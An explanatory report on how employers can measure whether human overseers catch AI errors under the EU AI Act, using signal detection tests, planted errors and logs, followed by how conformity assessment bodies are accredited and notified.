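An overseer's first judgement is useful only while they still have the skill to make a good one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

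Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more of every hundred patients.

The study was observational, and the patients, workload or schedule may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have become less attentive without the AI rather than less able. The study measured how well they worked alone, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes.

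Loss of skill still matters for Article 14(4)(d), under which an overseer must be able to disregard a system's output. A recruiter who has not ranked applications unaided for two years may no longer be able to judge them well enough to replace the system's ranking. An obvious precaution is to have overseers handle some cases without AI every month and track their performance, although the Polish study did not test whether this preserves skill.

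### Where oversight helped

Oversight has also worked in several settings. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance multiplied pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by about two and a half in the first period. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations, and 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Both percentages include the many observations in which the AI was right, so if a tool is rarely wrong, the 0.2% could still represent a large share of its errors.

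Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine piece gives similar examples, including British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice and people who took over from a self-driving car as it got into danger.

In each of these cases, the overseer seems to have had something to check the machine against. A driver can see the road, and a social worker may know things about a family that are not in the database. The bird-watchers in the image experiments were better at the task than the AI. By contrast, people who read a fake hotel review had only the text that the AI had already analysed, and they judged it less accurately than the AI did.

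Overseers need both access to the evidence and the skill to draw a conclusion from it that differs from the AI's. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues could see every mammogram and still followed wrong suggestions. A recruiter overseeing a ranking tool probably adds most when they know something the tool did not read, such as an applicant's explanation of a career gap.

Dividing the work between people and AI may achieve the same thing by design. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This supports having the tool check whether applicants hold the required licences and the recruiter judge the rest, although the association does not prove that the split caused the improvement.

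### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these experiments differ from real oversight in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The AI's error rates are unnaturally high, at 30% in the mammogram study and 50% in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial. A radiologist who saw that many mistakes at work would soon stop trusting the product. But people who know they are in an experiment may also pay more attention than they would in their normal work.

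In the 2026 update, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. Studies of crowdworkers may therefore underestimate how well professionals perform.

Some studies have found problems with oversight even among people with training and authority. American judges are allowed to ignore the risk scores they receive, and often do. According to the studies Green cites, they frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. These are earlier findings on older tools, but they are evidence against the idea that authority alone makes oversight work.

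*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real consultations and found a more favourable result. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists with the chatbot from those of colleagues without it. The notes should have differed if specialists had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, so copying was not widespread. However, the similarity does not show that the specialists would have caught a wrong assessment.

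Nobody has measured how well people oversee AI under the Act's own requirements, because those requirements do not apply yet. For now, an employer can learn more from its own records of overrides and their outcomes than from an experiment on other people, provided it finds out which overrides were right.

### Whether better AI makes errors harder to find

AI systems become harder to oversee as they improve. Green describes a mismatch in which organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Bauer (2026), a compliance consultant, argues in the theoretical paper *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that people's ability to oversee a system decays when the system is good.

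The 2024 meta-analysis is consistent with this concern. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* of 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). A 2024 trial with 50 American doctors and GPT-4 had a similar result. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors' median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

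It is plausible that people miss a larger share of errors as a tool improves, because they pay less attention when almost everything is right and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle. None of these experiments shows this directly, since they did not compare the same overseers on a weak and a strong version of one tool.

The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 recommendations. The overseer catches 60% of the older tool's errors but only 30% of the better tool's, and overrides 3% of correct recommendations from either tool.

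| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the overseer catches | 60 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations the overseer spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Wrong decisions after oversight | 67 | 43 |

The overseer reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 67 with the older tool, but raises it from 20 to 43 with the better one. In the second case, the overseer catches six errors and introduces 29, mostly through unnecessary overrides. The people affected are still better off with the better tool, but they would be even better off if the overseer intervened less often, unless the six errors caught were much more serious than the 29 introduced.

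An employer with a very accurate tool should therefore direct its overseer to the kinds of case where the tool is known to fail or a mistake would cause severe harm, rather than ask the overseer to redo every decision. In other cases, it should require a specific reason for overriding the tool.

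## Testing whether an overseer is fit for the task

An employer has to check both the recommendations its overseer rejects and the ones they accept to find out whether the overseer removes more errors than they introduce. A course certificate has no record of these decisions. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, warn that counting course hours does not establish that training worked. They add that the AI Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

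A performance test is more informative. The employer gives the overseer a set of recommendations, including some it knows are wrong, and records which ones the overseer rejects.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. They propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the AI's output. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

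Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. A recruiter who rejects every output has a hit rate of 100% but no sensitivity, because their false alarm rate is also 100%.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If a recruiter has 90% hits and 20% false alarms, *d′* is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.12. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0.

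A colleague with 80% hits and 10% false alarms also has a *d′* of 2.12. The two are equally good at recognising errors, but the first recruiter rejects outputs more readily. Response bias, *c*, is minus half the sum of the two *z* values, and a negative value means a tendency to reject. It is −0.22 for the first recruiter and +0.22 for the colleague. Low sensitivity calls for better knowledge or a different person, whereas an employer may be able to correct a response bias with clear instructions and feedback.

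### Defining the errors and building the test

The employer first has to decide which errors matter. The retail chain from the earlier example might choose three errors by the ranking tool: overlooking a required qualification, misreading a career break and undervaluing part-time work. Gan and Gan recommend that the employer also specify when the overseer must detect an error and what information they will have. A test only measures whether the overseer can detect the kinds of error it contains, so a recruiter who spots every error about qualifications may still overlook age discrimination.

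Unfairness is harder to test. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count violations, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Some unfairness also appears only across many applicants, so the chain's data analyst needs a test that uses whole hiring rounds, some with a planted bias, rather than single applications.

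*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to create test cases in science, and the same procedure suits testing overseers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known change, and records the conditions and the time taken. The chain could ask two experienced recruiters to assess an old application without seeing the tool's score. If they agree, the chain could delete one job from the tool's summary and lower the score to match. Because the chain made only one change, it knows what the recruiter being tested should find.

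Errors planted as a test are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but the reviewers found the first versions so easily that the test could not show which reviewers were better. Making harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Similarly, a recruiter will probably notice a 30-year-old with 40 years of experience, but may not notice that a relevant job is missing.

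Some of the correct outputs in the test should look wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends putting true but surprising statements beside the errors. The chain's test could include a former theatre manager whom the tool rightly ranks near the top.

Recruiters should give a reason for each ranking they reject, because they can reject a faulty one by luck. For example, a recruiter might reject a ranking because the applicant lives too far away, when the planted error was a missing job. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the actual error.

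### Testing before assignment

The recruiter should take the test before the chain assigns them to oversee the tool. They should work through cases they have not seen, on the normal screen and at the normal pace. The test should also require them to correct the errors they find, because noticing a bad ranking does not help the applicants if the recruiter replaces it with another bad one.

If the recruiter will have automated help, such as software that flags doubtful applications, part of the test should run without it. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that set how much their staff practise according to the quality of an automated checker. The organisation with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. Although these figures are simulated, they show why a good result with the checker on is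 little evidence of how well people will perform without it.

Chance has a large effect on the results of small tests. Suppose a recruiter catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%. The recruiter's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96% (the 95% confidence interval). Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the range to between 85% and 93%. But reviewing 200 wrong recommendations at three minutes each would take ten hours, and the recruiter would also have to review the correct ones.

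Estimates of *d′* are uncertain too. With 50 wrong and 50 correct outputs, a measured *d′* of 2.12 has an interval from about 1.5 to 2.7. When false alarms are rare, adding correct outputs reduces this uncertainty most. In an example by Gan and Gan, raising their number from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error from about 0.25 to 0.16 with no more planted errors. Most employers will have to treat individual scores as rough and pool them to learn how well the team performs.

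### When oversight adds errors

A test in which half the outputs are wrong can make an overseer look much more useful than they will be at work. In such a test of 100 outputs, the recruiter who catches 80% of errors and overrides 10% of correct outputs would reduce the number of errors from 50 to 15, of which 10 are missed errors and 5 are unnecessary overrides.

Now suppose the tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The same recruiter catches 40 of the errors and wrongly overrides 95 of the 950 correct outputs. If each wrong override creates an error, there are 105 errors after oversight (10 missed and 95 new), compared with 50 without it.

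The recruiter is as skilled as before, but only 40 of their 135 overrides, or 30%, are now right. Most are unnecessary, as with the very accurate tool in the earlier example.

An overseer should override an output when the expected harm of accepting it exceeds the expected harm of rejecting it. This is the case when the probability of an error is greater than

*C*<sub>F</sub> / (*C*<sub>F</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>),

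where *C*<sub>F</sub> is the cost of a wrong override and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed error. If the costs are equal, the overseer should override only when the output is more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is four times as bad, a probability above 20% is enough.

The table compares ways of using this recruiter, whose *d′* is 2.12 in every row. It assumes that when the recruiter replaces a wrong output, the replacement is always right. In the last row, the chain has identified 100 outputs of a kind that the tool often gets wrong, and 30 of them are wrong.

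| Way of working | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviews all 1,000 with the usual threshold | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| Reviews all 1,000, overrides only if an error is more likely than not | 19 | 7 | 38 |
| Reviews only the 100 risky outputs with the usual threshold | 24 | 7 | 33 |

Both changes bring the total below 50 without making the recruiter any more skilled. Reviewing only the risky outputs also takes a tenth of the time, not counting the random checks the other 900 would still need.

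The stricter threshold lets 31 of the 50 errors through, so the usual threshold is better if missed errors are much worse than wrong overrides. The usual threshold is better than no oversight when a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong override (95 ÷ 40). Missing an unsafe insulin dose probably does that much harm, but missing a slightly misranked job applicant may not.

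Overseers also change their threshold without being told to. In studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching X-ray images of bags had fewer hits and fewer false alarms when 2% of the images contained a threat than when 50% did. According to *XRIndex*, a paper on a selection test for security screeners, the rarity of threats seems to affect the threshold but not *d′*.

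If this also holds for recruiters, a recruiter who scored 90% hits and 20% false alarms in a test might catch only 60% of errors at work, with 3% false alarms, even though *d′* would still be about 2.12. An employer should therefore not present the hit rate from an error-rich test as the share of errors its overseer catches in practice.

### Test cases during real work

Many airports test their screeners on the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and the software records their performance. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the approved images. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that American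 clinical laboratories face a similar test, in which they must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

When an airport screener misses a projected image of a gun, the mistake doesn't let a real gun onto a plane. But an error planted in a real applicant's ranking could make that person lose out on a job, so AESIA restricts its "forced error" mode to test environments, although these may have the same data and cases as the live system. For medical systems, a separate environment is safer.

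A recruitment team could mix test cases into real work more safely by inventing applicants instead of altering the scores of real ones. The software would have to withdraw each invented applicant before any interview list or e-mail goes out, and mark the case in the logs so that it does not distort the selection rates. The withdrawal could still fail, and a run of planted errors could make the recruiter too suspicious of the real rankings that follow. Test cases also take time away from real applicants.

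Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests plausibly overstate how much people would detect in the real world, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They found no published test of this kind for the people at leading AI companies who review what automated monitors flag. Apollo Research, the organisation behind their report, has planted failures to test the monitors themselves.

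Secret test cases are also a form of workplace surveillance. An individual's scores are personal data, so under the GDPR the employer needs a legal basis for processing them and must tell staff what it collects. National employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for instance, works councils have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' performance. If the employer uses an AI system to evaluate its overseers, that system is generally high-risk under Annex III and also needs human oversight.

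The employer should tell recruiters about the programme but not which cases contain planted errors, and should not use the scores in decisions on pay. A recruiter who could lose a bonus by missing a planted error has a reason to reject anything that looks like a test.

### Pass marks, retraining and repeat tests

A pass mark should cover both hits and false alarms, and should be based on how much harm missed errors and false alarms cause. If the two are equally harmful, and the overseer catches 80% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong, oversight reduces total harm only if the overseer wrongly flags less than about 4.2% of correct outputs.

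Removing someone after one poor result would often be a mistake. Suppose the chain requires recruiters to catch at least 80% of the errors in a 20-error test. A recruiter who catches 85% of errors on average would still fail about one time in six. The chain could instead give more test cases to anyone whose confidence interval includes the pass mark. If the whole interval is below the pass mark, as with 30 catches out of 50 (46% to 72%), the recruiter should stop overseeing the tool, retrain and take a new test. A second clear failure would be a good reason to give the role to someone else.

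According to Gan and Gan, American nuclear reactor operators take an operating test every year, and those who have worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, periodic tests and a supervised return for those who fall short.

It is unclear how often overseers should be retested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises the question of whether every system update or change of staff should lead to a new round of tests, but gives no fixed answer. A reasonable rule is to retest when an update changes what the tool reads, how it scores or how it presents its results, but not when the change is purely cosmetic, such as a new button colour. The new test should include errors that the updated tool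 makes and should not repeat the old cases, because that would partly measure the recruiter's memory.

Regular tests between updates can reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs can distinguish someone who catches half the errors from someone who catches 90% at the same false alarm rate. It cannot detect a decline from catching 50% of errors to catching about 45%. To detect such small declines, an employer must combine results from several people or compare tests taken further apart.

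These tests cost money. *How to Test for Compliance* says that empirical tests need people with research training and that their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It suggests starting with a checklist and testing only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would suit small firms, but a checklist is least reliable for judging whether the overseer can recognise an error, which matters most here. Providers could reduce the cost by giving each customer test cases for every major version of the system, as long as they replace the cases before the answers become widely known.

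### Override rates, review times and logs

Of the figures employers already collect that seem to show good oversight, the override rate is the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show whether the recruiter overrode the right outputs. If the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, an override rate of 5% matches its error rate. But a recruiter could reach that rate either by correcting all 50 errors or by overriding 50 correct outputs, which would leave 100 errors. A falling rate could mean that the tool has improved or that the recruiter has stopped paying attention.

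Very short review times count against an employer, but longer ones are only weak evidence in its favour. A recruiter who spends six minutes on each application may be reading carefully or answering the phone, and an expert may reach a better decision in less time than a beginner.

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log listing only actions and times, even a complete one, cannot settle the legal question of whether a person was able to intervene. The record must also show what authority the person had at that moment and how much time they had to use it. For the recruitment tool, this means recording who had permission to change the ranking and when the rejection e-mails were due to go out. Janssen presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because even a detailed record may be false or describe an incompetent decision.

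A log should also contain the system's proposal and the person's final decision, as AESIA recommends. Without the proposal, nobody can tell whether the recruiter corrected an error or introduced one.

### What an authority could accept as proof

Clause 5.5.2 of the draft standard prEN 18229-3 is titled "Testing for automation bias". According to DIN's contents list, it shares a single page with the clause on awareness of the bias and the start of the clause on interpreting outputs, which leaves little room for test designs, sample sizes or pass marks.

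The draft is mainly for providers, so the clause probably concerns whether a system's design leads people to over-rely on it, rather than whether a particular employee is fit to oversee it. An employer could ask the provider for the results of any such test but would still have to test its own recruiters.

The Act does not list the records that would prove effective oversight, and no authority has had to decide what is enough because the duties do not apply yet. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and Gaube and colleagues judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An authority that adopted either view would want evidence of results as well as proof that a person was present. The following records could provide that evidence.

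| Record | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of errors and pass marks, dated before the first test | The employer did not choose its standard to fit the results | Whether the standard was strict enough |
| Test cases, verified answers and the version of the tool | The test matched the system in use | Whether real errors resemble the planted ones |
| Each overseer's hits, false alarms and number of cases | The person could tell wrong outputs from correct ones | How they perform on an ordinary day |
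| Permissions and time available for each decision | The person could have intervened | Whether they used the opportunity well |
| Independent review of a random sample of real decisions | Oversight reduced the number of errors | How the overseer handles rare but severe errors |

The date in the first row matters because, as *How to Test for Compliance* warns, a company can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

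The independent review in the last row comes closest to measuring what the EDPS describes. The chain could draw 400 past decisions at random and ask experienced recruiters to judge the applications without seeing the tool's proposal or the overseer's decision. Suppose they find that the tool made 20 errors and the overseer corrected 12 of them but introduced 4 new ones. Oversight would then have reduced the errors from 20 to 12. This would not be conclusive, since an overseer with no real effect would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. An authority would have good reason to ask for a larger sample, or to ask to see the result repeated in the next hiring round.

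## How a conformity assessment body is accredited and notified

An employer decides for itself how to test its overseers, but an organisation that wants to assess other companies' high-risk AI must satisfy a public authority, usually after a national accreditation body has accredited it. The Commission or another Member State can still object. Article 43 determines which providers need an assessment by such an organisation.

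### When a provider needs an outside body

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric system for which these are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| The same, but for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
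| Any other Annex III system, such as a recruitment tool | The provider |
| Product under Section A of Annex I, such as a surgical robot | Whoever the product law requires |

Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If a standard is published with a restriction, Article 43 requires a notified body only for the restricted part.

Slow progress on standards therefore creates work for assessors. The one harmonised standard available in October 2026 covers quality management but not requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. If no others are ready by December 2027, the supplier of a new stadium system will need a notified body, however well it has tested the software. Once all the standards exist, a supplier that follows them may not need an outside assessor.

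The provider of a recruitment tool can pay for a voluntary audit, but the audit does not replace the provider's own assessment, known as internal control. The Commission may extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other Annex III uses by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of notified bodies is a legal reason to keep recruitment tools under internal control.

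Under Article 74, the market surveillance authority for police, immigration and asylum systems will usually be the data protection authority. For systems that EU institutions use, it is the EDPS. These authorities act as the notified body only where the system needs one or the provider opts for one. A police system that fully follows the standards can reach the market on the provider's own assessment, as the stadium's can.

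The Digital Omnibus created another special case. Under the new Article 75 in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, paragraph 1e makes the AI Office responsible for it. The Commission must entrust the tests to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. If the body does the task badly, the Commission can withdraw it immediately. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

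In practice this mainly concerns biometrics, because systems related to Annex I products stay with national authorities when a company builds them on its own model. One example is a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells an emotion recognition system based on it. The wording suggests that the Commission, not the company, picks the notified body. It is less clear who assesses a face-identification system of this kind sold to a police force, since Article 43 points to the market surveillance authority and Article 75 to the AI Office.

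Products follow their own sector's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements, even if the product falls under Annex III as well. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option for products with high-risk AI, as long as the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

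A high-risk AI system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The assessor therefore has to judge how such a system may change, as well as how it performs when assessed.

### Accreditation against a standard

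Most applicants will start with accreditation. The national accreditation body checks the organisation against an international standard for the type of work it does. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) identify four relevant standards in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for the German accreditation body, DAkkS, but the article does not necessarily reflect DAkkS's views.

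| Standard | Type of organisation |
|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems |
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services |

When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any Member State had decided which of these standards applies to Annex VII, the Act's own procedure for assessment by a notified body. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, has named EN ISO/IEC 17065 as its preferred standard for that procedure.

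EA bases its reasoning on the two tasks in Annex VII. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system, meaning its organised way of designing, testing and monitoring its AI, and examines the AI system's technical documentation, which is product certification. A body accredited only to audit management systems has not shown that it can judge software, and an inspection body has not shown that it can audit a company's processes.

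The preference is not binding, but it gives authorities in different countries a common reference. EA also has a document, EA-2/17, that its members must follow when accrediting bodies that want to be notified. According to *Notified bodies*, a notice from the Italian accreditation body Accredia, EA has revised the document to cover several new EU laws.

When a manufacturer opts for an assessment of its whole quality system, EA often prefers a different standard, EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, but then also requires auditors to show that they can make professional judgements about the product. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the accreditation requirements suit AI reasonably well, but they criticise the procedures that accredited bodies have to follow.

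Under Article 32, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, insofar as the standard covers them. EN ISO/IEC 17065 is a general standard that is also used in certifying organic food, so meeting it does not establish that a body's staff understand AI. The Act has separate requirements for staff knowledge of AI.

Accreditation bodies usually inspect an applicant's files at its office and watch its staff carry out an assessment, which they call witnessing. Witnessing is difficult when a law is so new that nobody needs an assessment yet. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, has dealt with a similar transition for building products. Its *Transition of accreditation for the European Construction Products Regulation* describes a temporary accreditation under restrictive conditions, which can end once the office and witness assessments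 have taken place.

### Application, notification and objections

Next, the organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. Article 29, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires it to describe its assessment activities, the procedures it will use and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. The organisation encloses its accreditation certificate, if it has one, and any documents on existing designations under other product laws.

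The authority checks the application against Article 31's requirements on independence, staff and internal organisation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 30*, the authority may notify only bodies that meet these requirements. It enters the notification in an electronic tool run by the Commission, where the other Member States can see it.

Under the *Article 30 notification procedure*, the new body cannot start work immediately because the Commission and the other Member States first have time to object. They have two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. If one of them objects, the Commission consults the countries involved and the applicant, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

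The longer period exists because a notified body does not have to be accredited. An organisation without an accreditation certificate can instead give the notifying authority all the documents needed to verify its competence and monitor it regularly. The authority passes this evidence to the Commission and the other Member States and explains how it will keep checking the body.

This route could help an applicant whose national accreditation body has no AI programme yet. The six extra weeks of waiting matter little to an organisation that has prepared for a year. The greater difficulty is that the notifying authority must judge AI assessors without an accreditation body's help and convince officials in the other countries that its judgement is sound.

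Once notified, the body must update its documents whenever something relevant changes. If it stops meeting the requirements, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation under Article 36, depending on how serious the failure is. For example, the authority might restrict a body that has lost its only specialist in audio systems, but withdraw the designation of one that issued certificates without examining anything. The body must then tell the affected providers within ten days. The Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts, and can itself suspend or withdraw the designation if the Member State fails to act.

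A withdrawal can hurt providers that did nothing wrong. Certificates that the body issued properly stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. As long as very few bodies can assess face identification, providers of those systems may struggle to find a replacement.

### The codes that define a notified body's scope

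The codes in a notification come from Annex XIV, which the Digital Omnibus added. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, AIP codes cover products and AIB codes cover biometric uses. There are eleven AIP codes, one for each product law left in Section A of Annex I. They start at AIP 0102 because machinery, the former first entry, has moved to Section B. The three AIB codes are AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification, AIB 0202 for biometric categorisation and AIB 0203 for emotion recognition.

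A further set, which begins with AIH, describes the technology.

| Code | Technology |
|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Expert systems, other symbolic AI, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
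| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including AI agents |

An applicant combines a product or biometric code with one or more technology codes. Suppose a testing laboratory in Lyon wants to assess face-identification systems like the stadium's. It first asks COFRAC, the French accreditation body, to accredit it against EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the Annex VII procedure. Its application to the French notifying authority could then look like this.

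| Part of the application | The laboratory's entry |
|---|---|
| Activities | Auditing quality management systems, examining technical documentation, follow-up surveillance |
| Procedure | Annex VII |
| Use | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification |
| Technology | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Enclosures | COFRAC's certificate; proof of any existing designations |

If the authority notifies the laboratory on 1 March 2027 with the certificate, and nobody objects, the laboratory can start work in mid-March. Without a certificate, it would have to wait until the beginning of May.

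The stadium's supplier might later add features that the laboratory cannot assess. If the software also identifies people by voice, the assessment needs AIH 0202. If it sorts spectators by apparent age or sex, AIB 0202 may apply too. If the supplier rebuilds the software on a general-purpose model that can interpret images, the laboratory would need AIH 0301, even though the cameras, database and purpose are the same. This is because the code for images and video belongs to a group that excludes generative and general-purpose AI. A laboratory that expects such customers should apply for both codes at the start, if it has the staff to justify them.

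No code covers recruitment, education or credit scoring, because providers assess those systems themselves. If the Commission extended outside assessment to them, it would also have to add codes, which it can do by delegated act.

### Bodies already notified under product laws

Many future AI assessors already certify medical devices, lifts or protective equipment. The Digital Omnibus is meant to spare them a second full examination. Where the product law provides for it, an organisation can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies can use the same procedure and apply to the authority that designated them, and authorities may rely on the documents from that earlier designation. A body that works under several product laws applies only once, and its AI designation covers all of them.

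A body already notified under a product law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then, it can assess the AI in products covered by that law without this designation, provided the authority checked it against certain of the AI Act's requirements on independence and competence when notifying it under the product law.

What happens after that date is uncertain. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying, and its wording might allow a medical device body that applies in time to keep its interim power while the authority examines its application. But Recital 18 describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028 even if the authority had not finished. The high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028. On the recital's reading, the interim power would therefore expire six months before any manufacturer needed it and would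 be useful only for early assessments.

Under the same recital, organisations may also apply for designation after the 18 months. But a body that wants to certify AI in medical devices in August 2028 should aim to be designated by then, not just to have applied.

These bodies also do not yet know exactly what they will have to check. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for products already covered by a law that protects people at least as well. A body that trains its staff before then may prepare them for checks it will not have to make.

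### Product procedures without a quality management audit

Jacobs and colleagues compared Article 43 with the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which at the time still included machinery, and mapped which assessment procedures a manufacturer can choose for each product category. Most of these laws draw on a common EU set of modules, lettered A to H with some variants. In Module A the manufacturer checks its own production, while in Module H an outside body approves the manufacturer's entire quality system. They found that each module was available for at least one product.

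The table gives examples from their mapping. It covers only what the product laws require, without the additions in Article 43.

| Product | An available procedure | What the outside body examines |
|---|---|---|
| Toys that do not fully follow harmonised standards | Modules B and C | The design of the type |
| Some leisure boats | Module G | The individual boat |
| Some leisure boats | Module H | The quality system |
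| Safety components of cableways | Module H1 | The quality system and the design |
| Most custom-made medical devices | The manufacturer's own procedure | Nothing |

Module H1 is the closest equivalent to the AI Act's Annex VII, but only the laws on lifts and cableways include it. Modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit of the quality management system. For a product assessed under one of these modules, the original Article 43(3) would have required the notified body to examine the AI's technical documentation, but nobody would have had to audit how the company managed its AI.

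A one-time inspection may be adequate for an ordinary product such as a toy, which will not change its own design after it passes. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such an inspection is inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. A system can become steadily more biased because its own outputs influence the data it learns from. Whether anyone notices depends on how the company monitors the product after sale, which an auditor can judge only by examining the company and returning later.

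The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added the missing audit but deleted the rules on examining the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem. For a boat assessed under Module H, the outside body would have looked at the company's processes without having to test the AI.

The final law avoids both problems. The amended Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, applies the Annex VII rules on surveillance, and keeps most of the rules on technical documentation. The article by Jacobs and colleagues appeared in July 2026, ten days before the amendment entered into force, and its main objection to the product procedures no longer holds.

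Manufacturers that use the harmonised standards option may have no notified body, and the amended article does not specify who then assesses their quality management. Presumably they do so themselves. Internal control for systems such as recruitment tools has a similar weakness. The provider examines its quality management once, and Annex VI has no equivalent of the repeated surveillance that a notified body carries out.

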